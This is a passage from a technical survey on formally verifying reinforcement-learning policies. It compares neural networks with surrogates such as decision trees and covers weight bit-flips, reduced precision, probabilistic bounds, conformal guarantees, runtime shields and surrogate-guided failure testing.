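| 16 × 16 | 0.8% (±2.6 points) | 4.9% | Not finished after 45 minutes |

The policies for the 8 by 8 grid had done well in training, so their average reward did not reveal the problem. The third column shows how many false alarms can come from impossible memories. For the largest grid, the estimate is below 1%, but given the margin of error, the true share could be as high as 3.4%.

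These percentages are not the probability of a collision during a run, because the method weights all plausible memories equally, although some may arise constantly and others almost never. The classifier also learned from training runs, where the agent explored more than it would after deployment. Marzari and Marchesini did not fit memoryless trees to these policies, so we can again only infer how much a tree would hide.

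Direct verification can find a memory fault if the specification covers the possible memories as well as the observation, but a robustness check that starts from one fixed memory does not cover them. Marzari and colleagues observe that most existing methods test only small input changes over a fixed number of steps, which leaves out uncertainty about the memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) goes further and verifies recurrent policies against temporal logic specifications, for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The method needs a model of the environment and approximates the nonlinear equations of motion with linear pieces.

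A surrogate can also have memory. One approach converts a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine whose states each stand for a group of memories. But Marzari and Marchesini point out that the effort grows exponentially with the size of the network's memory, so this works only for small networks.

### Faults in the stored weights

A network's weights are stored as bits, and one wrong bit can change a weight a great deal. In an example from *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one flip changes an 8-bit weight from 85 to −43. In a standard 32-bit floating-point number, a single flip can turn 0.078125 into $1.25 \times 2^{124}$. Such errors can come from manufacturing defects, stray particles, deliberate attacks, or running a chip at low voltage to save energy. *BERRY* (2023) addresses the low-voltage errors for drones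 by training policies with artificial bit errors.

A decision tree has no weights, and there is no reason to expect faults in its stored thresholds to have the same effects as faults in a network's weights. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of a fault depends on how a policy is stored. They injected faults into policies for a grid with traps, some stored as networks and others as tables with a value for each action in each cell, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In the trained tables, bits stuck at 1 did about as much harm as bits stuck at 0. In the networks, bits stuck at 1 did much more harm, because most weights are close to zero and contain about seven times as many 0s as 1s. Tests on a table would therefore not have shown that bits stuck at 1 are the greater danger to the network,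 and tests on a tree could mislead in the same way.

They also tested a network that uses camera images to fly a simulated drone through buildings, repeating each case 100 times. Faults in the weights shortened the flights more than temporary faults in the camera image, which affect only one frame. The last layer was the most sensitive because it directly determines the action, and a tree has no counterpart to this layer. A Markov chain can include the effects of weight faults, but only if the engineer injects the faults into the network, records new runs and builds a new chain.

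Direct verification can address weight faults if the specification mentions them. Let $\theta$ be the network's stored parameters and $F_n(\theta)$ all versions in which up to $n$ bits of any one parameter have flipped. The property is then

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall \theta' \in F_n(\theta): \quad f_{\theta'}(x) \notin Y.$$

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so at 8 bits each there are more than 100,000 possible single-bit faults. To avoid checking them one by one, Zhang and colleagues' tool replaces a parameter with a range that contains its faulty values and computes bounds on the output. If the bounds are inconclusive, the tool uses an exact solver.

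The tests began with 55 combinations of network and property that a verifier had already proved for intact 8-bit networks. Allowing up to one, two or four flipped bits gave 165 tasks. The tool found a violation in 133, proved 14 and ran out of time on 18. A proof for an intact network therefore gives little assurance about the same network with a damaged weight. For every property, the tool proved on average at least 98% of the parameters harmless, so the violations came from a small minority. A random error would usually do no damage, and an engineer can protect the few parameters where an error could cause a violation. The networks are classifiers that choose between five pieces of advice. They were not trained by reinforcement learning, and each property concerns a single decision.

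### Reduced precision

Engineers often store weights with fewer bits so that a network fits on a small chip. This changes the policy slightly, even without a hardware fault. In the one-neuron network from earlier, the turn score is $1.5 - h$. If the chip drops everything after the decimal point, the score becomes $1 - h$, and the robot starts going forward at a distance of 1.33 instead of 1.5. The proof for the full-precision network guaranteed that the robot turns at every reading between 0.8 and 1.4, but it now goes forward at readings between 1.33 and 1.4. This change is far larger than the rounding errors that can undermine a verifier's calculations.

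A tree fitted to the full-precision network would also miss the change caused by reducing the network's precision. Unlike a bit flip during operation, reduced precision is known before deployment, so developers can verify the reduced-precision network itself or fit the surrogate to its actions.

Studies of reduced precision mostly measure reward. Wan and colleagues stored their grid policies in 8 bits without losing performance. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025), policies with only 2 or 3 bits per weight matched full-precision policies on simulated robots, though reducing the precision of the inputs could affect performance greatly. The paper leaves safety to future work. *BitRL* (2026) reports 1.4 times as much variance for agents built on 1-bit language models as for those built on 16-bit models, and advises against using the 1-bit agents for safety-critical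 tasks without extra safeguards.

A network can earn the same average reward after the change and still have a new rare failure, so none of these results shows that a safety proof still holds. *Predict Before You Deploy* (2026) instead defines the loss as the drop in the closed-loop success rate. Its method predicts this drop from how much the actions change on a fixed set of recordings. The method must first be calibrated on reduced networks whose success rates are known, because Jia's compressed robot-arm policy matched its teacher almost perfectly on recorded data and then failed every attempt.

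### When the simpler model is better

A surrogate may lack one of the network's faults because it is simpler, which is an advantage if engineers deploy the surrogate. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports trees that outperformed their network at landing a spacecraft, and suggests that the network had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training that did not help in new episodes. Lower precision can have a similar benefit. The low-precision policies in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* often coped better with noisy inputs than full-precision ones.

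The same advantage is misleading if the surrogate serves as evidence about the network, as with the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds. In one scenario, the network kept the grid running until about step 3,700 and the tree until about step 4,800. In another, the tree kept the grid running to the end but had a problem of its own, briefly loading one line to more than 120% of its capacity.

### Faults that nobody specified

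Direct verification also misses faults outside its specification. The 55 proofs for the ACAS Xu networks were correct, but they assumed intact weights. In experiments, most of the properties failed once the specification allowed a flipped bit. A proof for normal images would also miss a trigger, though this is an inference from the proof's scope, which excludes images that contain the trigger.

For some faults, the main difficulty is thinking of the property to verify. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that make decisions from readable concepts, such as objects and their relations. By inspecting these agents, they found and fixed a previously unreported problem in Pong, a game researchers had used for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* treats the problem as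 a case of *shortcut learning*, in which an agent relies on a cue that merely tends to accompany the right action. A verifier would not have found the problem without a property that described it.

The readable agents were the policies themselves, not surrogates for an image network. But an engineer can use a surrogate in a similar way, by looking for a suspicious rule in a tree, writing it as a property and checking that property on the network. This can uncover faults that nobody had thought to specify, if the tree has copied them.

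## Can the difference be bounded or made harmless?

Engineers can bound the difference or make it harmless, within limits. Some methods bound how far the network's behaviour can differ from the surrogate's, so a proof about the surrogate also applies to the network, with a known allowance for error. So far, these methods need a small network, a small environment or a known mix of test conditions. To make the difference harmless, an engineer can run a verified program alongside the network to block dangerous actions, deploy the surrogate instead of the network, or use the surrogate only to look for failures.

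### Ranges for action probabilities

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies that choose actions probabilistically, using a surrogate that allows everything the network can do. They divide the states into regions and compute, for each region, the lowest and highest probability that the network gives each action across its states. They compute these ranges from the network's weights, whereas the ranges Farooq and Iqbal proposed for their drones' neighbours come from samples.

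A small example shows how the ranges lead to a bound. A robot in a corridor can go forward or turn back. From the "far" region, going forward takes it to the "near" region, and turning back keeps it where it is. From the near region, going forward causes a crash, and turning back returns it to the far region.

1. *Bound the scores.* A solver finds the lowest and highest score the network gives each action in each region. In the far region, suppose forward scores between 0 and 0.5 and turning between 1.5 and 2.
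2. *Convert the scores to probabilities.* The network goes forward with probability $e^{f}/(e^{f}+e^{t})$, where $f$ and $t$ are the two scores. This is highest when $f = 0.5$ and $t = 1.5$, which gives 0.27, and lowest when $f = 0$ and $t = 2$, which gives 0.12. Suppose the same calculation for the near region gives 0.03 to 0.08.
3. *Add up the worst cases.* Let $u_k$ be the highest possible probability of a crash within $k$ steps. Then

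$$u_k(\text{near}) = 0.08 + 0.92\,u_{k-1}(\text{far}), \qquad u_k(\text{far}) = 0.27\,u_{k-1}(\text{near}) + 0.73\,u_{k-1}(\text{far}).$$

Both values are 0 for $k = 0$. For the far region, the formula gives 0 after one step, 0.022 after two and 0.037 after three. From any far state, the network therefore has at most about a 3.7% probability of crashing within three steps.

The bound holds because the network's real probability of going forward is always within the range, and the next state is always in the region the calculation uses. Taking the worst case at every step can only raise the result. The true probability may be much lower than the bound. It would be only 0.7% if the network always went forward with the lowest probability in each range.

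Smaller regions give narrower ranges, so Bacci and Parker keep splitting regions until every range is narrower than a chosen width. They use sampled states to decide where to split, but the solver computes the final ranges. Their printed formula for step 2 gives too low a limit for some scores, so it presumably contains a misprint. The table shows their lowest bound for each task.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Steps | Bound on failure probability | Time |
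|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, narrow range of starts | 2 × 32 | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 2 × 32 | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
| Stay behind another car | 2 × 64 | 7 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Balance a pendulum | 2 × 64 | 6 | 5.7% | 69 min |

A high upper bound on the failure probability is not evidence that a policy is dangerous. For the wide range of starts in the ball task, rectangular regions gave a bound of 63% in one setting, but eight-sided regions proved that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. The method gives no lower bound, so it cannot show that a policy's failure probability exceeds a given limit.

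Bacci and Parker prove the bound only for reaching an unsafe state within a time limit. The same reasoning would work for missing a deadline, so the bound would extend to task completion and recovery within a set number of steps. The main obstacle is computing time, since most of the step counts in the table are the largest they could check in three hours. The method also requires known equations for the environment.

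### Learned models of the environment

When nobody can write down the environment, an analyst can train an abstract model of it from data and bound the model's error. Define the error at a step as the largest difference between the model and the environment in the probability of any set of next states. If the expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step of a run, then the probability of any event over $H$ steps differs between the two by at most $H\varepsilon$, by the same coupling argument as for imitation errors.

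If the mission has no fixed length but continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, step $t$ takes place with probability $\gamma^t$, and the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mission lasts 100 steps on average, so an error of 0.0005 per step allows a difference of up to five percentage points.

This error measure also detects badly merged states. In the earlier chain that merged a corner with a dead end, a robot in the corner always returned to low risk after one step, but the chain gave this a probability of 1/6. The chain's error in that state is therefore 5/6, even though its crash probability is exactly right.

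*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) and the later *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* combine a learned abstract model with a simplified policy. A bound of this kind compares the model with the environment when the same policy acts in both. If that policy is the simplified one, the bound applies to the simplified policy, not the network it came from. The analyst must also estimate $\varepsilon$ from samples, so the guarantee is statistical and depends on which states the samples include.

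### Chains built by querying the network

An analyst with a finite model of the environment can avoid imitating the network by building a Markov chain from the network's own actions, as the tool COOL-MC does. The chain is exact for this network in this environment, so results for every PCTL property, including those without a time limit, apply to the network without any allowance for error.

However, the environment model may be wrong. *COOL-MC* describes a network that schedules repairs for three bridges under a shared budget. The probability of a safety violation over 20 years was 3.5%, compared with zero under the best possible policy. The calculation is exact, but the bridges' decay rates are invented, so 3.5% is not an estimate for any real bridge. When the COOL-MC tool was introduced in 2022, it assumed no formal relation between the training environment and the model used for checking,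 so engineers have to establish for themselves that the two match.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used a model based on about 17,000 records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trained policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model, but it relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, not on how the patient's condition was changing. Gross warns that such a rule could fail outside the training data. The policy's survival probability in the model would not reveal this weakness.

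The analyst also has to include the network's random choices in the chain. If a network turns away from an obstacle with probability 0.9 and drives into it with probability 0.1, a chain built from only the most likely action contains no collision. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares a method that includes these choices with one that follows only the most likely action. It also checks the environment model without the policy, but this runs out of memory sooner and gives only bounds over all policies.

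Because the network remains available, an analyst can test more on these chains than on chains built from recordings. One test in the bridge study rounds a single input before it reaches the network, rebuilds the chain and recalculates the probability of a violation. If the probability changes little, safety doesn't depend on that input's precise value. Dong and colleagues' chain of risk levels does not cover this form of robustness.

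The computation required depends on the number of reachable states. Three bridges rated on a ten-point scale have 1,000 combinations of ratings, and ten bridges have ten billion. A policy usually reaches only some of these combinations, but the number it reaches still grows quickly with the number of bridges.

### Surrogates for a single property

The narrowest surrogates predict only one property, such as the Turtlebot's smallest distance from any obstacle, given its starting position and the amount of sensor noise. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, bound the error of such predictions in four steps:

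1. Draw test conditions at random from a distribution the engineer has chosen, run the real system in a simulator and record the value each time.
2. Fit the surrogate to half of the runs.
3. Calculate the surrogate's error on each of the other runs and sort the errors by size.
4. Choose an error $d$ near the top of the list. For a 95% guarantee with 50 runs in this half, $d$ is the 49th smallest.

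A new run is a random draw like the other 50, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The probability that its error is no larger than $d$ is therefore at least 49/51, or 96%. If $d$ is 0.1 metres and the surrogate predicts at least 0.3 metres of clearance under all conditions, there is at least a 96% probability that a new run stays at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle. The guarantee still holds if the surrogate is poor, though $d$ will be larger.

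The method covers any property that assigns a number to a finite run, not only safety. Fan and colleagues used it to check whether a car with a weak engine gets up a hill within ten seconds, which is task completion with a deadline. Their procedure marked 88.7% of the starting conditions as safe and the rest as unsafe. They also checked whether a lane-keeping system settles, which resembles recovery. The method treats the system as a black box, so the size of a network doesn't matter.

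The guarantee is an average over all conditions, so the failures can be concentrated in one place. If 3% of starting positions lead through a narrow doorway, the robot could crash in every such run without violating a 95% guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible test results, so it is weaker for a region that has already passed. Suppose 10% of runs in a region fail badly, and the surrogate predicts that all succeed. With 50 comparison runs, the chance that at most one fails is 3.4%. In that case $d$ is small, and the region can pass as 95% safe. Fan and colleagues divided the hill task into 364 regions and split those that gave no clear result, so some regions could have passed by luck.

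Very small samples are a more basic problem. Fan and colleagues report a 95% level for blood glucose simulations with only ten runs per region. Half of these runs are available for comparison, which gives five errors, but their rule requires the sixth smallest. Using the largest of the five guarantees a level of only 5/6, or 83%.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, applied a similar idea to LAV, a driving system that includes neural networks. They trained a small network to predict the car's smallest distance from other road users, given conditions such as speed, fog and the position of the sun. They then took $\lambda$, the largest error in a sample, and used a verifier to check that the predicted distance minus $\lambda$ was always at least 0.1 metres. If so, then with 99.9% confidence the car stays at least 0.1 metres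 from other road users in at least 99% of cases.

Three of the ten scenarios passed. Some of the others may have failed only because the surrogate was inaccurate. In one braking scenario, the counterexample had a predicted distance of 5.5 metres, but $\lambda$ was 6.9 metres. In a scenario with a car running a red light, the surrogate predicted a distance of −5.8 metres, which is impossible.

Li and colleagues also discarded some runs. In one, the car stopped in the middle of the road for no reason while following a pedestrian. After they discarded the abnormal data and retrained, $\lambda$ fell from 13.4 to 0.7 metres, and the scenario passed. The stopped car kept a large distance from the pedestrian ahead, so the run was safe by the chosen measure, but the car failed to complete its task. The guarantee covers only runs without this fault. Fan and colleagues' method is less sensitive to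 a single strange run because it ignores the few largest errors.

Neither surrogate is needed to bound the overall failure rate. Li and colleagues' guarantee needs at least 1,582 samples by the formula they use, and these should be separate from the training data, which the surrogate probably fits better than new data. But 688 collision-free runs of the car itself would show, with the same confidence, that it collides in at most 1% of runs. A surrogate is more useful for finding which conditions are dangerous. Li and colleagues used theirs to map how the risk varied with the speed of other road users and their distance from the car.

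### Agreement on every input

If a surrogate and a network agree on every possible input, all properties of the policy transfer, including local robustness. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) tries to establish such agreement for small parts of language models, on a limited set of inputs. Its results are not about reinforcement learning, but they show how agreement on examples differs from agreement on a whole domain.

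One task is to decide whether a text needs a single or a double closing quotation mark. Somani wrote a search procedure that finds a short program for the task, and used a solver to compare the program with a small network that stands in for a circuit, a part of the language model. The program matched all the examples used to find it, but the solver found a counterexample, the string `!"!`. The program gave a double closing mark for it, whereas the circuit and its stand-in both gave a single one. For a similar task with brackets, the solver proved that the program and the stand-in agree on every input in the domain.

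In a larger experiment, Somani proved that part of a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses the correct quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The choice also stays the same under small changes to the network's last internal values. The checks took 67 seconds. But the proof applies to a rebuilt network, in which Somani had removed the normalisation layers, replaced an attention head (a component that moves information between words) with a program, and retrained a few parameters. Attempts to extract a small exact circuit without rebuilding the network had repeatedly come close but failed. One circuit for the bracket task matched on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones.

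An engineer could do something similar for a small policy. If the Turtlebot's software rounded each laser reading to one of ten levels and the target's position to one of 120 combinations of direction and distance, the network could receive only 1.2 billion inputs. A computer could run both a tree and a 32-neuron network on all of them and compare the outputs, and the engineer could add any differences to the tree as exceptions. The deployed robot would have to round its readings in the same way, so the engineer would be changing the policy to make it verifiable, as Somani did. The approach becomes impractical with more sensors, because each additional reading multiplies the number of inputs by ten.

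### A verified program as a shield

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) note in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a safety proof for a program "does not automatically lift" to the network it imitates. They therefore use the program as a *shield*, a runtime check that replaces the network's action when that action could lead to an unsafe state.

They build the shield in three steps:

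1. *Find a program.* They choose a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a pendulum's angle and angular speed. A random search then looks for weights that bring the program's actions close to the network's in the states the program visits. Unsafe states carry a heavy penalty. For one pendulum, the result was $a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$, where $a$ is the control action, $\eta$ the angle and $\omega$ the angular speed.
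2. *Find an invariant.* This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the program never leaves. Zhu and colleagues describe it by a polynomial $E$, with $E(s) \le 0$ for states inside. A solver looks for coefficients such that $E$ is positive in every unsafe state, is at most zero in every starting state, and never increases when the program acts.
3. *Split the task if necessary.* If the solver finds no invariant, they shrink the set of starting states until it does. They then find another program for the starting states that are left over, and combine the programs.

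At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action.

For example, consider a robot that can slow down by one metre per second every second, so from speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. The program is "brake", and the invariant contains every state in which the robot can still stop before the wall. Suppose the robot is 0.58 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, and the network's action would keep it at that speed for another tenth of a second. The distance would fall to 0.48 metres, but stopping would take 0.5 metres, so the shield brakes instead. After that tenth of a second, the robot is moving at 0.9 metres per second, 0.485 metres from the wall, and needs 0.405 metres to stop.

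The shielded system starts inside the invariant and stays there, because every action is either a network action that the shield has checked or an action from the program. The argument does not depend on any property of the network, so it holds for a network of any size and after any amount of retraining. It also holds if the network has a planted trigger, a flipped bit or an unusual memory, provided the shield works and receives the correct state. How closely the program imitates the network affects only how often the shield intervenes.

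### What the shield achieved

In their main pendulum experiment, Zhu and colleagues required the angle to stay within 30 degrees of upright and also limited the angular speed. They simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Without a shield, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. The shield prevented all these violations and overrode the network in 414 of the five million decisions, or about 0.008%. With a looser limit of 90 degrees, the shield never intervened.

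The unshielded networks failed in eight of the 15 tasks tested. The table shows five of these, again for 1,000 runs each. The pendulum's limit here is 23 degrees.

| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
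| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Line of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shielded networks settled faster than the programs in every task, which is a reason to deploy the shielded network instead of the program. Interventions can greatly outnumber failures. In the line of cars, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield intervened many times in a row. For the oscillator, only 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The others were unnecessary, since an invariant may exclude safe states.

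A more flexible polynomial can describe a larger invariant and so reduce unnecessary interventions, but it takes longer to find and evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by 4% and increased the extra computing time from 7% to 27%. For the line of eight cars, the search at degree 8 did not finish within two hours.

The shield guarantees only the safety property that the engineer wrote down, not task completion. If the network keeps commanding the braking robot to drive into the wall, the shield will hold the robot in place forever. The settling times in the table are measurements, not guarantees. Zhu and colleagues extended their method to programs with guaranteed stability, but that guarantee does not cover a network that chooses most of the actions. The proof also does not cover local robustness or resilience.

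The proof also depends on a model of the physics, both to find the invariant and to predict the next state. Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances up to a stated size, but a larger error could take the system out of the invariant. Their model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and uses a simple approximation that they say may be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. The shield also brakes too late if the braking robot's distance reading is 0.1 metres too high.

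When the physics changes in a known way, engineers can replace the shield without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues made the pole on a cart 0.15 metres longer than in training, and the network then failed three times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures with eight interventions. Building it took about four minutes, while training one of the larger networks in their experiments took at least 25 minutes.

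### Deploying the surrogate

If an engineer deploys the surrogate itself, as Bastani and colleagues intended, the proofs about it apply directly to the deployed system, as long as the model of the environment is correct. Those proofs can cover task completion, stability and local robustness, which a safety shield does not guarantee.

The surrogate usually performs worse than the network. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. Other trees have done much worse on the same task, including the pruned trees described earlier. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the self-driving program took more than three times as long to settle as the shielded network.

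A high reward also doesn't make a tree easy to verify, because a proof that the runner never falls would still need a model of its whole body. If the network uses camera images but the tree takes object positions, the tree needs separate software to find the objects. That software is often another neural network, which the engineer also has to verify.

### Looking for failures

Engineers can also use a surrogate only to find failures, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated humanoid. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a classifier on situations in which an agent had failed or succeeded during training. Their tool, Indago, searches for new situations that the classifier predicts are likely to cause a failure, and runs the agent only in those. It found 50% more failures than the best existing methods, and the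 failures were 78% more diverse on average.

An inaccurate classifier wastes runs, but any crash it leads to is real, and one crash is enough to show that the agent can fail. Proving safety requires showing that every run goes well, so replaying even a million successful runs is not enough if others remain. Replay can completely check only a policy with a small number of possible runs.

Some failures take more than one replay to confirm. If the policy or the environment is random, the robot may crash in one run and succeed in the next from the same starting position. A single crash refutes "the robot never crashes", but not "the robot crashes in fewer than 1% of runs". To refute a claim about a crash rate or average resilience, the engineer has to repeat the runs and estimate that quantity. A replay can confirm that the robot fails to complete a task only if the task has a deadline or the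 robot is provably in a loop.

If a search guided by Biagiola and Tonella's classifier finds no failures, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the classifier may direct the search away from kinds of failure that did not occur during training.
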